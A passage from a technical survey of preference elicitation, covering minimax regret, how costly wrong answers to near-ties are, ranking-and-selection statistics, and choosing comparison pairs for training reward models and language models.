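The current-solution strategy is a heuristic, a shortcut that usually works but has no strong guarantee. Its question can be nearly as good as the best one. In Viappiani and Boutilier's five-option example, regret starts at 0.5. The current-solution question could reduce it to 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the best question.

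They also show how to improve a current-solution question. Their theorem about shortlists holds for worst-case regret too, and so does the substitution behind it. The substitution again turns "C or A?" into "A or B?", the best question in the table, and the new pair never has a higher worst-case regret than the old one.

As with EVOI, the best single question may not be the best first question in a series. In simulations with a set of 81 products, the exact method, which asks about the pair that is best by worst-case regret, worked well for about 20 questions and then gradually fell behind the substitution method. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many pairs had the same score, which left little basis for choosing among them.

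The heuristic is also faster. With 506 options, finding the best pair took 277 seconds per question, while finding the current-solution pair took 0.72 seconds. The strategy is still used for much larger problems. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) combined it with a search for good routes through 300 cities when the user cares about seven objectives, and needed at most 25 comparisons.

### Simulated car renters and house buyers

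Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategies on two realistic problems. In the first, a customer rents a car described by 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and safety features, with about 62 billion possible combinations. In the second, a buyer chooses a house described by 20 attributes, with about 48 million combinations. They ran 45 trials on each problem, each with a simulated user who answered every question without error according to a randomly drawn utility function.

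On the car problem, minimax regret started at about 18% of the utility of the best car. The current-solution strategy reduced it to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160. The paper gives the number of unknown parameters as 150 when reporting this result, but lists 435 in an earlier description of the problem. Even using the lower figure, 80 questions is only about half the number of parameters. On the house problem, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

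Halving the largest gap did much worse on the car problem. Many combinations of features don't exist (there are no luxury sedans with four-cylinder engines, for example), and the strategy asked about parts of the utility function that didn't matter for any available car. Results from another strategy support this explanation. It also asked about the widest range, but only within the available car whose total utility was most uncertain. It did significantly better than halving the largest gap, though not as well as the current-solution strategy.

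The system could choose good questions without calculating regret exactly. On the car problem, the exact calculation took 83 seconds per question, and stopping it after five seconds barely changed the results. A simpler strategy took a tenth of a second. It considered only the car with the highest possible utility and the car with the highest guaranteed utility, and asked about the widest range in either. It did nearly as well on cars and about equally well on houses. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking about serious candidates, which EVOI also encourages.

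These tests used questions about single parameters. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking these as standard gambles, as in the prenatal-testing example, with a lottery between the best and worst cars imaginable. Eighty such questions would be a lot for a real customer, though the researchers consider even 160 reasonable when the stakes are high. They proposed but did not test the version that compares two whole options.

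Viappiani and Boutilier later ran simulations in which a renter chose between whole options, using 187 real listings from a student rental database. When the simulated renter picked a favourite from three flats at a time, minimax regret reached zero after about 35 questions, but the system was already recommending the best flat after about 25. With five flats at a time, regret reached zero after about 20 questions, and the system was recommending the best flat after about 10. In both cases, the last ten or so questions served only to prove that the recommendation was right.

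### Good decisions from incomplete rewards

Many decisions are sequences of actions, where each action affects which choices come next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the system moves between states and earns a reward for each action it takes in each state. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used minimax regret to find out what those rewards should be.

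The adapted current-solution strategy multiplies the uncertainty about each reward by how often that reward would come up. The system counts how often it would take an action in a given state under its own best plan and under the adversary's plan. A reward in a state that neither plan visits gets a score of zero, even if it is very uncertain.

They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The current-solution strategy found a provably optimal plan in under 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one in under 50. At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of their ranges. Halving the largest gap left only 15.6% of the uncertainty, but it reduced regret more slowly.

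In a second test, the system divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This problem had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

This is strong evidence that a system can make a good decision without knowing the whole utility function, but weaker evidence that decision-focused questions are easy to answer. In the first test, the system asked no questions about most rewards but up to eight about a few important ones. Each question splits the remaining range at its midpoint, so by the eighth question the midpoint is at most 1/256 of the original range away from the true value. If the system posed this question as a gamble, the two choices would be almost equally good. The simulated users could still answer correctly, but a real person might be guessing.

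### When the person is unsure

Choosing questions by regret does rule out some near-ties. Suppose the system stops asking once minimax regret falls to 0.5. Any current-solution comparison it makes before then must involve two options that could differ by more than 0.5, so it would never ask about two flats already known to differ by only 0.01. But the calculation uses the largest difference still possible, and the actual difference for this person may be tiny, as it is between A and C for someone with a w close to 0.6.

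Boutilier and colleagues assume that users can answer the questions "somewhat comfortably". In a footnote, they suggest treating "I don't know" as information, by adding a constraint that the two utilities are "close". Regan and Boutilier make a similar suggestion. In the flats example, suppose that "close" means within 0.5. If the person can't choose between A and C, then 10w is between 5.5 and 6.5, so w is between 0.55 and 0.65. The system can then recommend either flat, and the person will lose at most 0.5.

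An honest "I don't know" is therefore very useful here, because it narrows w to a fifth of its previous range and shows that the remaining choice hardly matters. However, the system needs a threshold for how close two options must be to prompt this answer, and that threshold may differ between people. Neither paper tested the idea.

Mistakes are harder to handle, since one wrong answer can eliminate the true weight. Viappiani and Boutilier say the main limitation of minimax regret is that it cannot deal naturally with noisy answers. With the current-solution strategy, a mistake also never produces a contradiction that would reveal it, because the strategy only asks questions to which either answer would be consistent with the person's earlier answers.

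*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) allows answers to contain errors within set limits and looks for recommendations that remain good under any such errors. One intended user is a Los Angeles agency that must choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. Wider limits protect against more mistakes, but each answer then rules out fewer possible preferences. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) handles inconsistent answers by using expected regret instead of worst-case regret. Expected regret requires the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

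### Knowing when not to ask

When minimax regret reaches zero, some option is best under every utility function that remains possible. In the flats example, this happens once the person has picked A over both B and C.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise this situation. Under its rule, a model should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask a question. If the request is impossible, it should propose changing one of the constraints. Where "acceptable" means "optimal", the rule for acting is the same as requiring zero regret.

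The tasks, which included choosing an apartment and scheduling a meeting, came in matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair had the same source of uncertainty, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 came on the half of the tasks where it should have acted, so it failed on about 14% of those and less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet showed a similar pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

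The wording of the instructions explains a good part of this. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right 77% of the time under the original instructions, and 98% of the time when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. The model could usually find the action that worked in every case, but it often failed to act on it unless the instructions made the required response clear.

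Under a rule that requires zero regret, a system will still ask about near-ties. Suppose one flat scores 5 on both features and another scores 5.01 for closeness and 4.99 for size. Neither is better for every w, so the system must ask which the person prefers, although the wrong choice would score at most 0.01 less than the right one. A system that measures regret and tolerates a loss of 0.01 would choose either flat without asking. In the tests where Li and colleagues left a preference unknown, the missing information was the order of two neighbouring items in a ranking, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than the next. Boutilier and colleagues had warned in 2006 that a system can't determine how good an imperfect choice is from rankings alone.

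## What a wrong answer to a near-tie costs

The argument for ignoring near-ties depends on the premise that a wrong answer to one causes little loss. The loss from a single mistake is only the difference in value between the two options. But people make the most mistakes on near-ties, and many small losses could add up to more than a few large ones. To compare them fairly, we have to multiply the loss from a mistake by its probability.

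### Middling gaps cost the most

Suppose a person chooses between two flats and gets the one they pick. If they choose correctly they lose nothing, and if they choose wrongly they lose the gap. With the logistic response model, this gives

expected loss = gap × P(wrong) = gap / (1 + exp(γ × gap))

When the gap is close to zero, the person is guessing and the expected loss is about half the gap, which is also close to zero. When the gap is large, the chance of a mistake shrinks much faster than the gap grows, so the expected loss is again close to zero. It peaks somewhere in between. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives

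(γ × gap − 1) × exp(γ × gap) = 1

Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that the average loss is largest when the gap is about 1.279/γ. At that gap, the person chooses wrongly about 22% of the time and loses 0.279/γ on average.

The table shows the curve for γ = 1. The last column is for a person who errs 10% of the time, whatever the gap.

| Gap | Chance of a wrong answer (logistic) | Expected loss (logistic) | Expected loss (always 10% wrong) |
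|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.189 | 0.05 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.279 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.142 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 1 |

Viappiani and Boutilier give three examples with γ = 3. A choice between utilities of 1 and 0 has an expected loss of 0.047, because the person picks the better option 95% of the time. A choice between 1 and 0.99 is almost a coin flip, but its expected loss is only 0.005. A choice between 0.66 and 0.33 has an expected loss of 0.089, close to the maximum of 0.093 for any pair. If the person is more reliable, with γ = 5, the loss falls to 0.007 for the first choice and 0.053 for the third, but stays at about 0.005 for the near-tie, where there was little to gain anyway.

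The system doesn't know the gap in advance, but its expected loss is an average over the possible gaps, so it can't exceed the peak either. The limit is higher for longer lists, at about 0.46/γ for three options and 1.1/γ for ten. To judge how small the limit for pairs is, Viappiani and Boutilier suggest considering two options that differ by exactly that amount, 0.279/γ. The person would pick the wrong one 43% of the time, so the most they can lose on average from one noisy choice between two options is a difference they would struggle to notice.

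The flats example shows how the losses add up across people. Suppose the system asks many renters "A or C?", with γ = 1 and each renter's w equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The gap is |10w − 6|.

| Gap between A and C | Share of renters | Share of the total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 to 3 | 50% | 75% |
| Above 3 | 40% | 18% |

Renters with a gap below 0.5 account for slightly less than their proportional share of the loss, which is little reason to ignore them. Ignoring very close pairs is easier to justify, because the 2% of renters with a gap below 0.1 account for only 0.3% of the loss.

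### If errors don't shrink with the gap

The expected loss peaks because errors are rare under the logistic model when the gap is large. If the person instead answers wrongly with the same probability at every gap, the expected loss is that probability times the gap, so it rises in a straight line and has no peak (see the last column of the table).

Near-ties still have the smallest average loss in that column. The loss from a mistake can never exceed the gap, so for a single choice between the two options the premise holds under any response model. But the questions that looked safe now have a larger average loss. With a gap of 5, the logistic person loses 0.03 on average and the person with a constant error rate loses 0.5. Even a slip rate of 3% would produce an average loss of 0.3 at a gap of 10, more than the logistic peak.

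Decision-focused selection favours questions with a lot at stake. If errors become less likely as the gap in value between the options grows, the answers to these questions are reliable as well as important. If not, the system relies most on the answers where a mistake would do the most harm. Such questions may still be worth asking, since guessing would do even more harm, but high stakes don't guarantee a correct answer.

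### One answer, many decisions

So far, each answer has settled one decision, but many systems reuse answers, and a wrong answer reused in N decisions causes N times the loss. Suppose a navigation app asks a commuter which of two routes they prefer, then follows the answer on every trip. With a gap of 0.01 and γ = 1, the expected loss is 0.005 per trip, or 5 over 1,000 trips.

However, the commuter has to answer only once, so the effort of answering is also spread over the 1,000 trips. Reuse multiplies the loss at every other gap too. The loss from a middling question would be 279 over the same period, so the loss from the near-tie is as small by comparison as it was before. But reuse makes some questions worth asking that would not have been for a single trip, and the system could even ask about the same near-tie many times.

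### Asking the same question again

Suppose the system collects m independent answers to the same question, perhaps from many people who share the same preference, and follows the majority. With γ = 1 and a small gap, each answer is right with a probability of about 1/2 + gap/4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−m × gap² / 8)

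Multiplying this by the gap gives an upper bound on the expected loss. The bound is largest when the gap is 2/√m, where it is about 1.2/√m. This maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

Hoeffding's bound is loose. Approximating the vote with a normal distribution gives smaller numbers that follow the same square-root pattern, and the table uses these numbers for 100 and 10,000 answers.

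| Answers to the question | Costliest gap | Chance that the majority is wrong at that gap | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 22% | 0.279 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 23% | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 23% | 0.0034 |

Asking the same question repeatedly lowers the peak in expected regret and moves it to smaller gaps. A gap of 0.015 is too small to matter much after one answer, but it has the highest expected regret after 10,000 answers, because the majority is almost always right about larger gaps.

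*Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures* (Chick, 2003) found the same pattern when a company runs noisy simulations to choose between two designs. In one example, quadrupling the number of runs halved the difference between the designs at which the expected loss is largest, from 2.66 to 1.33, and halved the limit on the expected loss, from 0.576 to 0.288. Chick used normally distributed noise, so the peak is not specific to the logistic formula.

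Whether repeated asking is worthwhile depends on how often the system will reuse the result. Suppose asking for each answer reduces utility by 0.01, and the majority may be wrong at most 5% of the time. For a gap of 0.1, the system needs about 1,080 answers and breaks even after about 250 decisions. For a gap of 0.01, it needs about 108,000 answers and breaks even after about 240,000 decisions. Making the gap ten times smaller means it takes roughly a thousand times as many decisions to break even, because the system needs a hundred times as many answers and each correct decision gains a tenth as much.

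The system could also choose m without knowing the gap, by minimising the asking costs plus the worst expected loss. At the same price of 0.01 per answer, the best m is about 660 for 1,000 decisions and about 66,000 for a million. The total cost rises from about 20 to about 2,000, while the cost per decision falls from about 0.02 to about 0.002. So reuse does make near-ties more important in total, but by much less than the factor of N in the original objection.

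This calculation needs no limit on the gap because answering a question takes the same effort whatever the gap is. In a live test, a company gives some customers one version of a product and some another, and then gives everyone the winner. The customers who receive the worse version during the test lose more when the gap is larger, so their possible loss is unlimited unless the gap is limited. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) shows that minimax regret gives no useful guidance on the size of such a test unless the designer can limit the possible gap tightly enough. Even then, the recommended size can depend heavily on the limit.

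The calculation only holds if the answers are independent. Someone who answers the same question 100 times will probably remember what they said before. Asking more people doesn't help either if their errors are systematic, because errors that lean the same way don't average out.

### Small mistakes on a larger scale

A more serious objection is that the system may ask about one pair of options and then decide between a different pair. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.51 on closeness and 0.49 on size. Options scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by only 0.02, and with γ = 1 the person picks the wrong one 49.5% of the time. If the decision is between those two options, the regret from a wrong answer is 0.02. If the system concludes from that answer that size matters more and chooses (0, 1000) over (1000, 0), the regret is 20.

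The premise is about the gap between the options in the question, but the loss depends on the gap between the options in the decision. The two gaps are the same only if the system asks about the options it is choosing between.

One reply is that the method should ask about the large options. They differ by 20, so under the logistic model the person would choose wrongly about twice in a billion comparisons. With the small options, it would take about 27,000 independent answers to reduce the error rate to 5%.

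EVOI would favour the direct question, provided the system knows which decision it faces. Suppose w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the system has to choose between the two large options. Knowing w exactly would be worth 250. Asking about the large pair provides almost all of that value, while asking about the small pair has an EVOI of about 79. If the system could ask only about the small pair, 79 would still be enough reason to ask, even though the gap between the two small options can never exceed 1. Decision-focused selection will therefore ask about near-ties when the answers inform a large decision.

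Asking directly also works only if people can judge the large options, and the logistic model may overstate how well they can, as it did with the invented flats scoring 100. If they can't, the system has to rely on small comparisons, and a mistake on one of them can cause a loss as large as the decision allows.

### The case for seeking out near-ties

Zhao and Jun seek out near-ties because they aim to put every pair on a list in the right order, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few answers as possible. If δ = 0.05, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that the finished model orders at least one pair wrongly.

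They start with an ideal case in which the true weights are known, and ask how a planner should divide the questions among the pairs. The best plan minimises this quantity:

largest value, over all pairs, of (uncertainty about the pair's gap / size of the gap)

Many older methods minimise only the uncertainty. Dividing it by the gap changes which questions to ask, because a system can order a pair with a large gap from a rough estimate but needs a very precise one to order a near-tie.

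The gaps aren't known in advance, so Zhao and Jun offer two methods that estimate them as the system asks questions. The simpler one gives each pair a range of plausible gaps and asks about the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. If the estimated gap is 2, give or take 1, the order is already clear and the pair needs no more questions. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the range still has to shrink by 0.3 on each side.

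The more elaborate method is guaranteed to order every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in the number of answers it needs is the square of the quantity above, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of answers needed by any method with the same guarantee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their main term is within a constant factor of this bound, and the constant depends on how large the gaps can be.

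They illustrate the advantage with a list of d pairs, each of which depends on a different weight. All the gaps are 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that spreads its questions evenly needs about d/ε² answers, while the simpler of their two methods needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.01, the even method needs about a million answers and the simpler of their methods about 10,100.

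In the same example, about 10,000 of the 10,100 answers go to one pair with a gap of 0.01. If every wrongly ordered pair counts as one error, the system needs those answers to meet its guarantee. If errors are weighted by the loss they cause, it could stop after about 100 answers and lose at most 0.01 on the remaining pair. Those who would ignore near-ties and those who wouldn't can accept the same response model and mathematics but disagree about whether to weight errors this way.

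Counting wrong answers makes sense when the designer doesn't know which comparisons will matter later. A feature that makes a difference of 0.01 in the current pairs could make a large difference in later ones, as in the example with the large options. Ordering every pair correctly now helps protect against large mistakes later.

Learning the correct answer to a near-tie only partly protects against larger losses. Suppose a system has correctly learned that the person with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1). From this it can infer only that closeness has the larger weight, so it might estimate the weights at 0.9 and 0.1. It would then choose (1000, 0), which is worth 510 to the person, over (0, 2000), which is worth 980, for a loss of 470.

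The experiments also give only qualified support to the idea that near-ties are informative. In one test of 100 artificial pairs, 60 had gaps of 0.61 to 1.00 and the other 40 had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09. Always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than every other method, including random choice. This concentrated the questions on the 40 hard pairs, which all depended on nearly the same combination of weights, so the answers gave too little information about the rest. Zhao and Jun's method performed best because it also accounts for how much is still unknown about each pair.

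Another of Zhao and Jun's tests comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. They trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot replies, then had each model pick the best of eight new replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models scored the picks. Models trained with Zhao and Jun's simpler method made picks that scored higher on average than those of models trained with any of five alternatives, although some differences were within the margin of error. A method designed around the number of errors can therefore improve decisions too.

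Other studies of language models also disagree about small gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping pairs with small gaps because they are difficult. Melikidze and colleagues prefer pairs with large gaps. Their two large-gap rules also outperform rules from research on "dueling bandits" (methods that learn by comparing pairs of options). Those rules usually pair two strong replies.

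But the gap in the 2025 paper is the difference between the implicit scores that a model already trained on preferences gives to the preferred and rejected replies. A small gap may mean that the replies are nearly equal, or that this training did not teach the model which is better. The method selects from comparisons that people have already made, so it can show which existing answers are useful for training, but it doesn't involve asking anyone to judge a near-tie.

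### Counting mistakes or weighing them

Statisticians faced the same choice long before language models, in a field called ranking and selection. The task is to find the best of several options from noisy measurements, such as simulations of competing factory designs. Statisticians can judge a method by its probability of correct selection, which is the chance that it picks the best option. They can also judge it by its expected opportunity cost, or expected regret, which is the average difference in value between the best option and the one it picks.

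Chick gives an example in which the two measures rank two methods in opposite order. The first method is wrong 99% of the time with a penalty of $1, so it costs $0.99 on average. The second is wrong 1% of the time with a penalty of $1,000, so it costs $10 on average. The first has a much lower probability of correct selection, but its average cost is about a tenth of the second's. Chick and Wu (2005), in *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, noted that most work had used the probability of correct selection, although opportunity cost makes more sense in business.

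Even researchers who counted errors usually made an exception for near-ties. Their methods use an "indifference zone", the smallest difference that matters to the decision maker, and guarantee a high probability of correct selection only if the best option leads by at least that much. Otherwise, the number of measurements needed could grow without limit as the gap approached zero. Zhao and Jun's guarantee has no such zone and instead assumes that no pair is exactly tied, so a very small gap can make the required number of answers enormous.

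In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) apply the same idea to medicine, where one trial can determine the treatment of a whole population. Researchers usually choose a trial's size to allow a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that does. Manski and Tetenov would instead make the trial large enough to keep the maximum regret below a chosen amount, ε. If two treatments differ by less than ε, either is acceptable, so the trial doesn't need to determine which is better.

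One suggestion is to set ε to the smallest difference that matters clinically. One study of blood pressure drugs used a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of patients who reached the target. A study of an ointment for preventing infections used 5 percentage points. Someone has to choose a similar threshold for a preference-learning system.

In *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, Branke, Chick and Schmidt tested 19 methods on thousands of simulated problems. Some methods stopped measuring once the estimated probability of correct selection was high enough, others once the estimated opportunity cost (how much worse the chosen option is than the best one) was low enough. In a test with two options, stopping by opportunity cost took fewer measurements to reach a given error rate, even though error rate counts all wrong choices equally, regardless of their size. Both rules were much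 more efficient than taking a fixed number of measurements, because they could stop early when the evidence was clear.

Li, Gao and Shi (2022), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures*, report that with a very large number of measurements, the best way to divide them among the options is the same whether the goal is to minimize the probability of a mistake or the expected loss from it. The probability of each mistake falls exponentially as measurements accumulate, so multiplying it by the fixed gap in value between the options makes little difference by comparison.

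This shared solution puts most of the effort into near-ties. If the measurements are equally noisy, an option that is 0.01 worse than the best is measured roughly 10,000 times as often as an option that is 1 worse. A system that weighs errors will therefore also concentrate on near-ties if it has to keep asking. It saves effort only if it can ask just a few questions or can stop once the remaining loss is small enough.

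## Whether decision-focused questions prove easier in experiments

In simulations, Wilde and colleagues found support for part of their claim that questions chosen by regret are easy to answer.

### Regret against information gain

In their tests, a robot learns how a person would like it to move. Every route has a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot doesn't know the weights. Regret is a ratio here instead of a difference:

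regret of a route = its cost to the person / cost of the person's best route

A regret of 1.5 means that the route costs the person half as much again as the one they should have had.

To choose a question, the system samples many sets of weights and finds the best route for each. For each pair of routes, it adds the regret of taking the first route when the second set of weights is true to the regret of the reverse mistake. It multiplies this sum by the probability of each set of weights given the answers so far, then asks about the pair with the highest score. Multiplying by the probabilities makes the system less likely to choose extreme but implausible pairs. If the regrets add up to 4 but each set of weights has a probability of 10%, the score is 0.04. A pair with a sum of 2.5 and probabilities of 20% scores 0.1.

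The baseline was the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues. This was a demanding comparison because that rule already gives less weight to questions the person is likely to get wrong.

Wilde and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a car drives on a three-lane road near another vehicle, and the system has to learn four weights, for heading, lane-keeping, speed and distance to the other car. The second task adds features such as acceleration and sideways movement. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a space with 18 areas that the user wants it to seek out or avoid, so the system has to learn 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. The system asked ten questions in each run, and the researchers repeated each driving task 200 times.

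They measured error in two ways. The weight error depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones:

weight error = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle)

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The path error is the regret of the learned route minus 1, so a path error of 0.05 means the route costs the person 5% more than the best one.

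| Task | Chance of a correct answer, regret | Chance of a correct answer, information gain | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 weights | 0.94 | 0.84 | About equally good |
| Driving, more features | 0.96 | 0.92 | Regret better from the fourth question |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | 0.99 | 0.99 | Regret much better |

In the first task, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the car drove about equally well under either method. Regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead in the last two rounds.

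In the second task, neither method learned the weights well. Information gain started better but made little progress after the sixth question and finished with a median path error of about 0.05. With regret, the median and mean path errors were both close to zero by the eighth question.

The two methods differed most clearly on the third task, even though they were equally bad at learning the weights. Choosing questions by regret identified the best route in nearly all runs after five questions. Choosing them by information gain still left an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

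In the driving tasks, the questions for each method came from different pools. Regret used pairs of routes that were each optimal for some set of weights, while information gain used pairs of random routes. Wilde and colleagues report that using the optimal routes for information gain as well made no difference.

The regret-based questions were therefore easier in two tasks out of three, at least for these simulated users. But their ease doesn't explain the better behaviour. They were easier by the widest margin in the first task, where the behaviour was about equally good. In the third task the questions were equally easy, yet the regret-based ones led to much better behaviour, most likely because they asked about weights that affect the route.

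The regret-based questions also didn't stay easy. In the fourth, eighth and tenth rounds of the first task, the average chance of a correct answer dropped and varied more between runs. The two routes in each question had become very similar in cost, which Wilde and colleagues take as a sign that the system had nearly finished learning.

### Easy by construction

The simulated users followed the logistic response model, so a larger gap in cost between the two routes always made their answers more reliable. The chances in the table come from putting that gap into the model's formula, not from observing how often people chose correctly. With γ = 1, a gap of about 2.75 gives a 94% chance of a correct answer, and a gap of about 1.66 gives an 84% chance.

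The experiment therefore shows that choosing questions by regret produces pairs with larger gaps, which supports the third step of the argument for ignoring near-ties. It can't show that people find those pairs easier, because that assumption is built into the simulation.

Unlike the simulated users, the learning system treated every answer as 85% reliable when it updated its beliefs, however large the gap. If the users had behaved that way, both methods would have scored 0.85 in every round of every task, and the difference in ease would have disappeared. The regret-based system still learned well with the wrong response model, which suggests that it is robust to this kind of error.

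The simulated users were also unusual. Wilde and colleagues drew the users' true weights at random, and they note that this includes people who would want the car not to follow the road. They left a study with real users to future work.

### Evidence from real people

Bıyık and colleagues asked people to rate how easy the questions were, but both of the rules for choosing questions that they compared were parameter-focused. Their study therefore doesn't test whether decision-focused questions are easier.

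Other research with real people changes the form of the answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers alternatives to choosing between two robot movements, including rankings and scaled comparisons, where the person also indicates how strong the preference is. On a scale, someone who can hardly tell two movements apart can say so instead of guessing. Wilde and colleagues suggest a simpler version that lets people say both routes are equally good.

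A third form of question asks the person to adjust one option until it is as attractive as the other, for example by saying how much larger flat B would have to be to match flat A. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) cites a study in which 83 roofing professionals needed only about 15% more time and mental effort for these questions than for ordinary comparisons. The answer is also much more informative than a simple choice, because it gives the rate at which the person would trade one feature for another.

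If that result holds more widely, changing the form of a hard question could be better than avoiding it. An adjustment question still works when two options are nearly equal, because the person can answer that B needs hardly any change. But roofers judging products in their own trade may be better at answering such questions than patients or first-time renters.

### An exploration robot and a library of physics papers

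Some other comparisons measured only the quality of the result. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) simulated a robot that explores places such as the sea floor, looking for things that interest a scientist. The connection is too slow to send every image, so the robot must choose which to send. The scientist labels each one as interesting or not, and the robot uses the labels to plan where to go next.

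Their method checks whether a label for each unlabelled image would make the robot choose a different path. If so, it calculates how much more reward the new path would bring, and averages this over the two possible labels. They call the criterion "regret", but the calculation is essentially EVOI, because it compares the best decision given the label with the decision the robot would make now.

The experiments compared the decision-focused method with information gain, random choice and sending images at regular intervals. They used 69,120 simulations, some on artificial maps and some on a map made from a photograph of a coral reef. The decision-focused method matched or beat the others at every connection speed, and in some conditions it collected up to 17% more reward than the next best. The advantage was small when the connection was fast enough for almost everything to be labeled, or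 so slow that the robot learned very little.

Information gain predicted more accurately which parts of the map the scientist would find interesting, but as in the first driving task, learning more about the person's preferences didn't lead to better decisions. The simulated scientist labelled every image without hesitating, so these results don't show which images a person would find easier to judge. The simulated car renters of Boutilier and colleagues and the dialogues of Dong and colleagues have the same limitation.

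Pallone and colleagues found little difference between a parameter-focused rule and an alternative when they simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers. The parameter-focused rule picked the question expected to reduce entropy the most. The other picked the question expected to leave the fewest mistakes in later predictions of which of two random papers the reader would prefer. Each rule did slightly better by its own measure, at several levels of noise and of prior knowledge about the reader.

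The entropy rule required far less computation. Choosing from 15 papers gives 105 possible pairs, each of which is a question the entropy rule must score. The other rule checks each of these questions against 105 possible test questions, which takes 11,025 calculations. With the same amount of computation, the entropy rule could consider 149 papers instead of 15. Pallone and colleagues expect that it would then perform better than the other rule.

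They also proved that some reduction in entropy is unavoidable. Suppose the system has to predict a reader's favourite among n papers. Whatever questions it asks,

chance of a wrong prediction ≥ (initial entropy of the favourite − information gained − 1) / log₂ n

If 16 papers are equally likely to be the favourite, the initial entropy is 4 bits. After gaining one bit about the reader's weights, the system must still be wrong at least half the time. With only two papers, the right-hand side can't exceed zero, so the formula sets no limit in the case they simulated.

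This result supports parameter-focused selection less strongly than it may seem to, because the rival rule wasn't fully decision-focused. It counted a wrong prediction about two nearly equal papers as heavily as one about two very different papers. The test question was also a random pair, so almost anything the system learned about the reader could be useful. The result is good evidence that entropy works well when all comparisons matter equally, but it doesn't apply to a case like a renter choosing one of three flats.

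Burnat also uses entropy as a substitute for decision quality. The system designs products or portfolios with several competing goals, and at each step it either evaluates a new design or asks the user a question, whichever has the higher estimated value for its cost. Although the method is described in terms of value of information, it values a question by the expected reduction in entropy, so its choice of questions is parameter-focused. Burnat reports 25% lower regret than rival methods on two difficult test problems, but none of those rivals scored questions by their effect on the decision.

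Before it estimates that value, the system picks the pair of designs whose ranking varies most across its sampled weights. Like plain uncertainty sampling, this step ignores how much better one design is than the other, so it can pick pairs that are nearly tied.

### Choosing pairs to train a language model

When companies train language models on human preferences, generating replies is cheap but paying people to compare them is expensive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many replies to each prompt and paying people to compare only the most useful pairs. The system chooses all the pairs before anyone compares any of them.

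The setting is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The goal is a model that gives replies people prefer without moving too far from the original model. The shortfall is the difference between the best achievable score on this goal and the trained model's score.

Their main result is that, once there are enough comparisons, one quantity determines the shortfall up to constant factors. With n comparisons,

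shortfall ≈ constant × trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

Here I is a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's choice of replies, and Σ measures how much information the chosen comparisons give about each parameter. The trace is the sum of the product's diagonal entries. The approximation summarizes an upper limit on DPO's average shortfall and a lower limit on that of any method using the same pairs. The two limits differ only in their constants.

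A case with two parameters shows what this means. Suppose the first has an effect of 100 on the replies and the second an effect of 1, and each comparison reveals something about only one of them. If a share s of the comparisons goes to the first parameter, the trace is

100 / s + 1 / (1 − s)

A system designed to estimate both parameters equally well would split the comparisons evenly, for a total shortfall of 202. The best split gives 10 of every 11 comparisons to the first parameter, for a total shortfall of 121, which is about 40% smaller for the same number of human answers.

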